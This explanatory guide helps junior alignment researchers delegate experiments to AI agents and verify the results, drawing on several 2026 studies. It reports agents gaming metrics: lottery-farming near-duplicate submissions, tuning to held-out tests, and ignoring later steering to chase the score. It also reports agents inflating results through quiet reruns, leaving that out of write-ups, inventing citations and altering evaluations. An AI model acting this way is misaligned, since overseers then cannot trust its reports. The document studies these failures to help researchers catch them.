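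In an outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also found that people are poorly calibrated when answering such questions.

Better access has not resolved the uncertainty. METR saw internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it.

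Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in making their agents look productive, so the less flattering details in their accounts deserve more trust. These include the low rates of full delegation in 2025 and OpenAI's high failure rate on inference code. Goodfire's list of its agents' mistakes is similarly credible because the company was building and promoting tools for this work.

### What the accounts reveal about juniors

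Anthropic did not report its 2025 results separately for junior and senior staff, and most of the remarks about juniors came from senior people. One thought Claude was making junior engineers more productive and bolder in their choice of projects. Another said they mainly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they had developed by programming "the hard way". They thought that earlier in their career they would have needed to make a deliberate effort to keep learning instead of accepting whatever the model produced.

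Anthropic says its employees progress from tasks that someone else has specified, to goals for which they design the approach, to deciding which problems are worth working on. Agents are most capable at the first stage, where new staff have usually begun. Anthropic has also used the entry-level researcher as a benchmark for its models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate that job, and in the staff survey it asked how likely it was that the model could soon fill such a post.

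Better evidence on the effect of experience comes from outside the company's staff. In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 users that did compare people with different levels of expertise. Those with more expertise succeeded more often, but experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. If the same is true of alignment research, a junior researcher might get most of the benefit of experience well before becoming an expert. However, these were coding sessions, and it is usually easier to tell whether an agent has succeeded at coding than at running an experiment.

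## Delegating: turning a question into a task for an agent

An experiment has no built-in test of success, so a researcher who delegates one must do more than describe it. They must decide whether the question suits an agent, what to ask for, how to score the work, which data to keep the agent from accessing, how much of the procedure to specify, and what the agent must record. Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme (April and August 2026) tested several of these choices by experiment.

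### Whether to delegate

Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, divide AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning into five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the AI does | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Answers questions in a chat | Asks, and evaluates the answers |
| 2 | Writes code or text but does not run it | Thinks, reviews and decides |
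| 3 | Carries out a task, running and correcting its own code | Reviews each output and assigns the next task |
| 4 | Works through a research plan for hours or days | Steers and audits |

A researcher may use several levels within one project. At level 3, the researcher usually notices a badly framed question when the first result comes in. At level 4, the agent moves from one experiment to the next without waiting for anyone, so it may spend a whole night on the wrong question. Zimmer and colleagues recommend level 4 when there are many possibilities to search. In one session of more than 20 hours, their agent ran over 40 experiments testing changes to a training algorithm.

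Level 4 also works best when a computer can score each attempt. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the April study, chose a problem with this property. In weak-to-strong supervision, a strong model learns from labels that a weaker model supplies, much as future AI systems may have to learn from people less capable than themselves. Here both models had to pick the better of two chat replies, and the strong model was about eight times the size of the weak one. The metric was the performance gap recovered:

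PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

where w is the weak model's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak one, and c is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If w were 60% and c were 80%, a strong model that reached 70% would score 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. Each copy had an isolated workspace, and they exchanged findings and code through a forum. The run took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

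The two efforts were not equal. At eight hours a day, the two people would have worked 112 hours, and they were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The problem was also unusually convenient because it had a single objective measure of success. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the study, stresses that few alignment problems have one.

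With a convenient problem, one explanation covers hundreds of attempts in a long run, so a researcher can reasonably spend days getting the task and its scoring right.

### What to ask for

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or thinking about reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents, which had no assigned directions, soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the model train on its own labels. This team made slower progress but still reached almost three times the human score.

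More detailed instructions gave much worse results in earlier trials, in which Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance for the agents to carry out. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work, and agents that had to follow them could not change course after an early bad result. The researchers had also expected some of the successful directions to fail.

Those detailed ideas came from a model, whereas the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested ideas from people. In it, agents trained small open models to reduce ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with harmful requests). Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method the agents proposed got about 30 minutes of training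 on one graphics processor.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea, which the study's team then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

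Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted a plan and could not revise it after seeing it fail, while the agents learned from every result. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on the model's general abilities. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would exceed the true value by about 8 points. The inflation is probably smaller because real methods differ in quality, but a single human idea's score is not inflated in this way.

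Chen and colleagues tested the human ideas more fairly by using them as starting points. They launched 30 runs that each began with one human idea and 30 that began without one. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully before they could improve it or abandon it for something better. Both groups reached similar scores, but the runs without a human idea still had access to human thinking, because every run could draw on a survey of published methods. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method shared a core mechanism, which was training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it would without pressure.

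In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner also gave each of five agents a different human idea for preventing jailbreaks. Teams set up this way explored more widely at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods and their final scores were no better.

This seems to conflict with the April finding that different starting points helped. The April comparison used one team of nine for each condition, so chance may explain part of the difference. The August agents also ran on a newer model and worked on failures with a large published literature. On a well-studied problem, a junior researcher probably gains little from working out a detailed method before handing the task over. Giving each agent a vague direction takes almost no effort and may stop several agents from doing the same work.

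### Which metric

People had carefully prepared the scoring before the August agents started. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every candidate benchmark, to confirm that the labels were right and that the model was showing the relevant behaviour rather than misunderstanding the test. They also picked models with room to improve.

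For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. They then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies k numbers together and takes the k-th root. A method that fails to improve any one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

For example, in one run on sycophancy, the best method closed 37% of the gap on a benchmark about feedback but only 1.1% on one about personal disputes. Its overall score across three benchmarks was 4.5%, whereas an ordinary average would have been about 13%. This scoring gave the agents a reason to work on the hardest benchmark instead of adding to their gains on the easiest.

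Using several benchmarks mattered. Chen and colleagues had one team work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team had not worked on, it closed only 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%).

A safety metric also needs to be paired with a measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model can look safer by refusing more. When teams worked on single jailbreak benchmarks, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods had closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the accepted ones. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

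They also rejected methods that damaged general abilities, but this check was fairly weak. They compared the trained and untrained models on 200 to 300 questions for each ability, and rejected a method only if the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. With so few questions, the check could miss a fall of 11 points or more. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and all passed. A researcher who sets such a check needs to calculate the smallest harm it can detect.

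### What to hold out

Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces but let the agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The agents could therefore tune their methods to the test, and some gamed it outright. The 0.97 is a score on data that guided the agents' search.

Tasks not used in the search give better evidence. With some retuning, the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, still double the human baseline. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on code.

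Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full write-up identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The researchers suspect that their simple way of extracting the model's preferences was at fault. They also found that the agents tended to exploit features specific to the models and data they were given.

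The August study held out data more strictly. For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept a hidden benchmark in files that the agents' user account could not read. The hidden benchmark had to test the same cause of the failure with different material. For instance, lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different problems, and a remedy for one may not fix the other. On all ten failures, the method that scored highest in the search also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

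A held-out test loses some of its value once anyone uses it to make a choice. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so they tested the chosen methods again with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a model then grades the responses. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

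The Petri audits also showed that a higher metric did not always mean a safer model. On deception, where lower audit scores are better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method with a middling metric scored 5.4, and the method with the highest metric scored 5.7. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods on each of two failures, too few to tell whether the benefit really levels off.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The agent's best training data brought the early version to a Petri alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the model Anthropic released. The experiment was closer to production conditions than the April trial, but the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so the 65% is not a held-out result.

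### How much procedure to prescribe

During development, Wen and colleagues tried giving agents a fixed workflow: propose ideas, make a plan, write the code, test it, run the full training, analyse the results and repeat. This did worse than no workflow. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, agents following the workflow went straight to a full experiment, while agents without it first ran a small test of the assumption. The researchers did not confirm this at full scale.

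Zimmer and colleagues, by contrast, give their agents ten standing rules, each of which they wrote after seeing something go wrong.

| Rule | What agents did without it |
|---|---|
| Keep promises | Announced a full evaluation, then skipped it |
| Never alter the evaluation | Changed the number of test samples to save time, which also improved the score |
| Never invent citations | Made up plausible references |
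| Finish all work that needs no human input | Kept stopping to ask whether to continue |
| Fix crashes before dropping a method | Ran out of memory and concluded that the method could not scale |
| Change one thing per experiment | Combined two changes, hiding which one had helped |
| Test in stages, from quick checks to the full evaluation | Drew conclusions from small trials |
| Work out the best possible result first | Reported a small gain as a success without asking how much was possible |
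| Record everything, including failures | Lost results when their working memory filled up |
| Verify before claiming | Built on a formula with a missing factor of two |

Most of these rules set standards for the work and let the agent choose the order of the steps, so they fit what Wen and colleagues found. But Zimmer and colleagues also prescribe an eight-step loop for every experiment, which looks much like the workflow that did badly in April. Neither side has strong evidence. Zimmer and colleagues rely on their own experience and six case studies, not on comparisons of runs with and without each rule.

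Whether a rule helps also depends on what the run is for. An agent must change one thing at a time to find out why a method works. If the aim is only to get the best result, it can reasonably combine several changes, and the methods in the August study did become more complex as the runs went on.

Restrictions on the method can matter more than rules about the process. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search but allowed only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The best methods closed 4.5% of the gap when agents could construct their own data and 6% when they had to use public data, compared with 26% when the method was unrestricted. When agents could construct their own data and also use self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the output probabilities of a better-behaved version of itself, the figure rose from 4.5% to 19%. Each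 of these results came from a single run, but a junior researcher who tells an agent to "fine-tune on examples of good answers" may unknowingly rule out most of the available improvement.

### What the agent must write down

The August agents proposed 1,601 methods, far too many for people to rerun. Before training, each agent had to write a mini-paper explaining why the failure occurs and why the method should help. The mini-paper also had to cite at least five earlier works, give the training objective and settings, describe the data, and declare any outside models or test data used. The system froze this text before the agent saw any results, so the agent could not change its reasoning to suit the outcome. A separate AI monitor compared the mini-paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed or if the text left out details needed to repeat the work.

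Zimmer and colleagues require a similar entry for every experiment, with a goal, a hypothesis, the method, the files changed, the results, an analysis and next steps. But their agents file the whole entry after the experiment, so they could adjust the hypothesis to fit the results. A junior researcher can fix this by having the agent save its prediction before it runs the experiment.

A mini-paper can reveal a flaw before any training starts. Chen and colleagues give a shortened example about sycophancy. The model answers a question, a scripted user objects, and training rewards the model for keeping its answer and penalises it for giving way. The shortened example doesn't mention checking that the first answer was correct. Without that check, the method could teach a model to defend its mistakes. A reader who clearly understands what sycophancy is can notice this without knowing how to program.

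### Questions without a good benchmark

In both studies, people chose the problem, models and tests, and decided which shortcuts to forbid. The agents did nearly everything else. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. If they are right, designing the evaluation would be the most important part of delegation for a junior researcher.

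That conclusion comes from problems where a measure was available. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. On others, human judgment is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research contains many tasks of this second kind.

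Their main example is measurement. Nobody can safely put an advanced AI system in a position to do serious harm just to see what happens, so researchers use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal about the system's behaviour in a real situation. No benchmark can score that judgment. Seemingly crisp tasks also contain fuzzy decisions. For example, an agent that searches for misbehaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

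Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes on such tasks to be especially hard to catch, because training rewards agents for work that looks right to people. Later experiments expose errors in most sciences, but an error in alignment might come to light only after developers had released a dangerous system. This is a prediction, not a measurement, and the stakes are much lower in a fellow's sycophancy experiment.

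The little direct evidence on open-ended questions is discouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave agents questions from two unpublished conference submissions and had the original authors review the resulting papers. The agents fell short. The researchers read the full logs to find out why and found that the agents had violated instructions, among other failures.

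Without a benchmark, the researcher has to do more than choose a measure. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether a model flatters people about their plans over long conversations. An agent at level 3 could collect 200 conversations, and the researcher could label 50 of them by hand, which would probably force a clearer definition of flattery. The agent could then build an automatic grader and test it against held-out labels. Letting agents work at level 4 on reducing the flattery would make sense only if the grader agreed well with those labels.

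Agents may eventually take over some of this work too. Chen and colleagues propose a system that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a full evaluation. But METR found that none of its model-designed evaluations were useful, so people probably still have to do most of the work for now.

### A vague request and a better one

Suppose a junior researcher tells an agent, "Fine-tune the model to be less sycophantic, and get the caving rate as low as you can." The agent writes 500 training dialogues in which the user is always wrong. It tries 30 variants, tests them all on the same questions, and reports that the best one lowered the caving rate from 40% to 12%.

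The agent did what it was asked to do. But the model may have learned never to back down, and the 12% is the lowest of 30 noisy scores. With a run-to-run spread of 4 points, luck alone could account for about 8 points of the improvement. The researcher wanted to know whether training on polite firmness reduces caving on unfamiliar questions, but asked the agent for the lowest number it could find.

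A better specification might look like this:

| Choice | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Question | Does supervised fine-tuning on dialogues where the assistant keeps to correct answers and accepts valid corrections lower the caving rate on unfamiliar kinds of question? A fall of less than 5 points is too small to matter. |
| Freedom | The agent chooses the data, wording and training settings. It lists other promising methods but does not try them. |
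| Metric | The geometric mean of the gap closed on three kinds of question: factual, arithmetic and reading comprehension. |
| Counterweight | Acceptance of valid corrections, measured on 1,000 questions. Reject a method if its confidence interval falls entirely below the untrained model's. |
| Held out | Medical and legal questions with differently worded objections, in files the agent cannot read. The researcher scores them once, after the agent has settled on a method. |
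| Comparison | Twelve seeds of the final method and twelve of a control that trains on unrelated text. Report all 24. |
| Written record | Before training: the method, the reason it should work and a predicted caving rate. Afterwards: every attempt, including failures, and 50 randomly chosen dialogues for the researcher to read. |

The choices of 1,000 questions and twelve seeds follow from simple calculations. If the untrained model accepts 80% of valid corrections, a 200-question test has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the trained and untrained models' intervals could still overlap after a fall of 11 points. With 1,000 questions the margin is 2.5 points, and the check would catch a fall of about 5 points. Using twelve seeds for each version instead of five reduces the standard error of the difference in caving rates from 2.5 points to about 1.6, so a real 5-point improvement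 would usually be detectable.

The restriction to supervised fine-tuning is deliberate, because the question is about that method. If the researcher only wanted a less sycophantic model, the August results suggest that they should remove the restriction.

This specification still depends on the researcher foreseeing what could go wrong. Wen and colleagues designed their tests to resist gaming but predicted none of the ways their agents gamed them. A junior researcher will probably miss things too, and could start with a trial of four or five attempts, read everything the agent produces, and revise the specification before leaving the agent to work overnight.

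## Checking: finding out whether an agent's result is true

Suppose an agent has run the sycophancy experiment and reports that its method cut the caving rate from 40% to 29%. Faulty code or test questions that leaked into the training data could have produced that number. The drop could be due to chance, or the agent could have gamed the metric. The number could also be accurate but measure something other than what the researcher asked about, or the agent could have claimed more in its write-up than the experiment showed.

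Some of these faults take minutes to find and others take a day of computing, so the order of the checks matters. Repeating a result with twelve new seeds is of little use if the result answers the wrong question. The times in this table are rough guesses for an experiment of this size.

| Fault | What it might look like here | Check | Researcher's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers another question | The agent measured how often the model repeats any answer, right or wrong | Put the claim beside the question written before the run | 10 minutes |
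| Overstated write-up | The summary gives the best of 30 variants and omits the other 29 | Trace each number to its results file and count every attempt | 30 minutes |
| Gamed metric | The model never backs down | Read 50 random dialogues and compare successive versions of the method | 1 hour |
| Leaked data | Reworded test questions appear in the training dialogues | Search for overlaps and for any access to held-out files, then test on new questions | 2 hours |
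| Faulty code | The scoring script counts an apology as caving | Run the script on cases with known answers | Half a day |
| Noise taken for an effect | Another seed gives 37% | Repeat the method and the control with fresh seeds | Half a day, plus a day or more of computing |

Bugs are hard to find by reading code, particularly for someone who did not write it. Running the script on cases with known answers makes them easier to find. A dummy model that always caves should have a caving rate of 100%, and one that always repeats its first answer should have a rate of 0%. If the script returns a different rate for either model, it has a bug.

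The untrained model's score needs checking too. If the agent tests that model with the wrong answer format, or cuts its replies short, almost any training will appear to help. Human researchers have made this mistake in published work on reinforcement learning, where some trained models turned out to be worse than the untrained models were when measured properly.

Sometimes the test itself is flawed. When OpenAI examined a coding benchmark of about 730 tasks, an automatic pipeline flagged 27.4% of them as broken and human annotators flagged 34.1%. Some tests required details that weren't in the instructions, so correct solutions failed. Others covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

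Most of these checks depend on records that developers of research agents often don't release. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 24 working systems that automate parts of research. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. A researcher who runs their own agent can avoid this problem by telling it to save its seeds and logs.

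A check that takes more work is to give a second agent the written method, without the code, and have it rebuild the experiment. If the two versions agree, a bug in the first is less likely to explain the result, although two copies of one model may make the same mistake. If the second agent can't follow the written method, the researcher probably doesn't understand it either.

### How much luck adds to the best score

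As in the search by Chen and colleagues' agents, the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and the size of the error can be calculated. Suppose an agent makes 150 submissions that are all equally good, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation σ of 2 points. The best of n such scores will exceed the true value by about

σ × Φ⁻¹((n − 0.375) / (n + 0.25))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For n = 150 the proportion is 0.996, which corresponds to 2.64 standard deviations, so the best score will be about 5.3 points too high. Most of this inflation comes early. It is already 3.1 points after 10 submissions and 4.5 after 50, and reaches only 6.5 after 1,000.

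A chart of the best score so far would look like steady progress even if all the submissions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance. The expected number of record scores among n such submissions is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, counting the first submission as a record. For 150 submissions this is 5.6, so the chart would typically show four or five upward steps without any real improvement.

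Rerunning the winning method with fresh seeds helps show whether its score was luck, because the new scores weren't used to choose it. Suppose the untrained model scores 60, none of the 150 methods improves on it, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. The winner will score about 65.3, but five reruns of it will average about 60, with a standard error of 2/√5, or 0.9 points.

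In practice some methods will be better than others. If their true quality varies with a standard deviation of τ, the share of the winner's lead over the average submission that should survive repetition is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ = 1 and σ = 2, the winner would lead by about 5.9 points and keep about 1.2 of them.

The inflation can return if the researcher uses the repeats to choose again. Repeating the top ten methods five times each and reporting the highest average could add up to 1.4 points of luck, so the final estimate needs another set of seeds. Fresh seeds also don't remove luck in the choice of questions. On a 500-question test, the measured caving rate of a model whose true rate is 38% will vary by about 2 points depending on which questions are included. A method that happens to suit those questions may do well with every seed, so detecting this kind of luck requires new questions.

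### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Agents can also exploit noise deliberately. In lottery-farming, an agent resubmits near-identical work until it gets a higher score by chance. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety nonprofit, found this in two of three case studies from August 2026.

In each run, four to six Claude agents received a task and a description of the metric. They submitted findings, each with a hypothesis and a result. The system scored every submission on a held-out evaluation and posted the score on a leaderboard. The agents could read one another's work. A run usually lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

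Arcadia's team struggled to judge the quality of these runs. It tried the metric, surveys of researchers and detailed reading of transcripts, and now relies most on what it calls check-ins. Partway through a run, the team copies the agent's conversation to avoid disturbing the original, and asks the copy what it is working on. Another model then compares the agent's stated goal and behaviour with what the researcher wanted, and gives a score from 0 (the agent is pursuing only the metric) to 100 (it is pursuing the intended outcome). The team can also run check-ins on saved conversations after a run ends.

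The first task was to teach a model bundles of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could complete a bundle after seeing only part of it. The metric was accuracy on held-out data, provided the model remained coherent. The researcher reported that the run had gone well and that all the agents had stayed focused on valuable work. The best score had also risen steadily.

The check-ins turned up three problems. One agent had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor's. Another had decided the public metric was uninformative and was optimising directly against the held-out one. A third had concluded that the held-out metric was mostly noise and made more than ten near-duplicate submissions in a row. The researcher had missed all of this despite knowing the task and the metric. Arcadia thinks the cheating was too minor to harm the run as a whole, but the second agent's held-out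 scores were no longer a fair test.

In the second run, the agents had to install a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) that would survive random further fine-tuning without harming the model's general abilities. The metric was far too easy, and submissions reached the maximum score almost immediately. The agents then devised harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make the backdoors last.

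Arcadia considers this by far the most successful of the three runs. It suggests the agents were free to pursue the task's purpose because they could not raise their score any further. When the team repeated the run with one fewer agent, the agents again noticed that the metric was saturated and built stronger tests. But both runs used the same task, which may just have suited the agents.

This run was hard to check because the agents' descriptions of their work became almost unreadable. Arcadia reports the same drift in all its long runs. One submission had the phrase "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution" in its title. This seems to describe a comparison that switches two ingredients on and off, but someone reading it the next morning would have to find out what "keying" and "meta" meant. They could ask the agent to explain, but would then have to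 check the explanation too.

In the third and most open-ended task, the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions about AI safety are spreading to the safety researchers who use it. A language model scored each version of the post. The agents soon worked out how the judge behaved and decided that its scores were noisy. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed except in its wording and sentence order. All the agents were resubmitting the same material in the hope of a new high score, so the assumption that all submissions were equally good was nearly true.

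Arcadia's team noticed the agents farming the score and tried to steer them back to proper research, but the agents continued. Their original instructions told them to maximise the score, and they prioritised those instructions over the later ones. The task also fixed the conclusion in advance, which may have encouraged them to cut corners.

A second attempt at this task used Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5 and a different number of agents, and it ran for 16 hours instead of 6, with no interventions. The agents again farmed the judge. The researcher dismissed the whole run, and this time missed some good work. One agent, after restarting with an empty memory, stopped resubmitting and gathered data from the Alignment Forum. It then lost first place on the leaderboard and went back to chasing the score.

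In both attempts, the agents' main evidence was the share of code changes to Inspect, a toolkit for testing models, that Claude had written. That figure may well be accurate, but it doesn't show whose opinions the researchers hold.

An agent can lie in a check-in, and asking directly about its goals may affect its answer. Its submissions are better evidence because they record what it did. If an agent says it is doing careful research but its last ten submissions are nearly identical, the researcher should rely on the submissions rather than the agent's description.

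### What reviewers found in agents' papers

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger body of work, 117 papers on 13 areas of computer science written by three agents, though the models are now old. An automatic reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. Human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, averaged 5.42.

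This reviewer could barely tell good papers from bad ones. It scored ICLR's accepted papers only 0.25 points above the rejected ones, while the conference's human reviewers put them 1.52 points apart. When Zhang and colleagues used reviewing agents that could also open the code and logs, the average scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. The researchers themselves then compared the papers with the underlying files.

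| Agent | Paper contradicts its own files | Fake or incorrect references | Too few experiments | Departs from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 8% | 41% | 21% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% | 26% | 18% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% | 82% | 33% |

None of the papers was good enough for a top conference. Someone who checked only for invented numbers would have passed nearly all of Codex's papers and missed their main weakness, that many were small pilot studies. When Codex repeated eight of the topics on much faster hardware, its average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The rates are probably different for current models, but the contrast between these three agents suggests that researchers who switch to a new agent should check again which mistakes it makes.

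In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found another kind of failure. Agents attempted the research questions from two unpublished papers, and the people who wrote those papers reviewed the attempts. The research team read all the code that the agents had committed and found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with attractive hypotheses and dropped them when tests failed.

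The reviewers still gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, partly because the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. One agent tested a few signals inside a model to see whether they would show when its data had changed. When those failed, it concluded that no useful signals existed. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Tracing the paper's numbers to their files would not have exposed the mistake.

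The agents caught some errors themselves. The main agent was instructed to double-check its helpers' work, and it found all five cases in the logs where a helper had invented or misrepresented results. AI reviewers also raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with so many minor complaints that the agents gave all the comments similar weight. The study could not establish how accurate the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

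*AutoResearch* (2026) gives some further support for built-in checking. It describes a system whose agents review one another's ideas, and reports 5 "issue events" for that system, compared with 11 to 27 for others. However, the developers made this comparison themselves, and such a count can include only problems that somebody noticed.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which agents inflated their scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave each agent 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new training technique, then compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that the models had not seen. Judged generously, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that technique's gain. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch allowed for the method's slower training and counted only the legitimate part of the work. Claude Fable 5 claimed an improvement it had not made.

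Both agents had rerun near-identical training and benefited from the random variation. In its transcript, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups described the new mechanisms in detail without making clear that these did little and drew on existing methods. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. Checking each sentence would therefore have missed the main problem, which was what the write-ups left out.

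The logs were just as important with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's technique, which it had probably seen in training, but it did not disclose this. The transcript showed that it had searched the starting code for the technique's initials.

These studies differ in what the agents had to do to succeed. At Epoch and Arcadia, the agents had to raise a number, and some of them gamed the metric. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to satisfy reviewers, and responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The studies used different models and only a handful of runs, so this difference in behavior may have other explanations. Still, a junior researcher can first check for ways the agent could have met its instructions without doing the research.

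### Looking only for the faults one expects

Arcadia's team suspects that a researcher who already has an opinion of a run will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find. This could explain both of its researchers' misjudgements, because someone who thinks a run went well asks for the best findings, and someone who thinks it was worthless may not ask for anything.

Expectations about agents are often wrong. Before sharing any results, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict what the agents would do. Ten expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not, and they were right. But of the eleven who answered in full, seven expected the agents to cherry-pick results and nine expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents did neither, so a reviewer who checked the papers only for cherry-picking would have found nothing wrong.

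Reading a random sample helps because the researcher's expectations don't affect what they read. If a fault affects a share p of the submissions, the chance of seeing it at least once in k random submissions is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Near-duplicates made up roughly 5% of the submissions in Arcadia's first run. A random sample of 20 submissions would include at least one near-duplicate 64% of the time, and a sample of 50 would include one 92% of the time. But a near-duplicate looks normal on its own, and a reader can only tell that the agent has stopped trying anything new by looking at the submissions around it. So it would be better to read a few stretches of ten consecutive submissions than the same total number scattered through the run.

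The wording of a request to an AI log reader also matters. Asking "Did any agent cheat?" encourages it to look for one kind of fault. The researcher could instead ask for the ten submissions that contributed least and the ten that contributed most, without saying how they think the run went.

### Measuring the human check

Ding and colleagues argue that human review is a check like any other, and that someone has to measure its accuracy. An approval does not show whether the reviewer could tell a sound result from a faulty one, so the record looks the same whether the reviewer examined the evidence carefully or approved the result without examining it.

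One survey ranks eight kinds of check, starting with the hardest for an agent to pass when its result is wrong. Formal proofs, which a computer can verify, come first, followed by tests that run the agent's code. Expert human judgment comes sixth, and a model's judgment of its own work comes last. One agent in the survey claimed success on all eight of its tasks but had no verified result for any of them.

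Experiments on people who work with AI advice support doubts about human reviewers. Explanations from the AI do not reliably help people separate good advice from bad. A debugging exercise meant to reveal a model's weaknesses made people rely on the model less in general instead of more selectively. People who overestimate their own ability tend to reject advice they should accept.

A reviewer may also see too little to find the fault. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave feedback to a coding agent after seeing only its programs' output. The agent never fully completed a task, because many different bugs can produce the same output. It began to make progress once the feedback included information about the code. A junior researcher who looks only at an agent's graphs is in a similar position.

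*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about software teams, where the human reviewer may arrive too late or have no practical way to check the work. It adds that nearly all the evidence on human oversight predates agents that can work alone for long periods, so it is unclear how well it applies to someone checking a 16-hour run.

A simple calculation shows why a reviewer's record of approvals and rejections is not enough. Let e be the share of an agent's reports that are wrong, c the share of wrong reports that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct reports that the reviewer rejects by mistake. The share of approved reports that are wrong is then

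e(1 − c) / (e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f))

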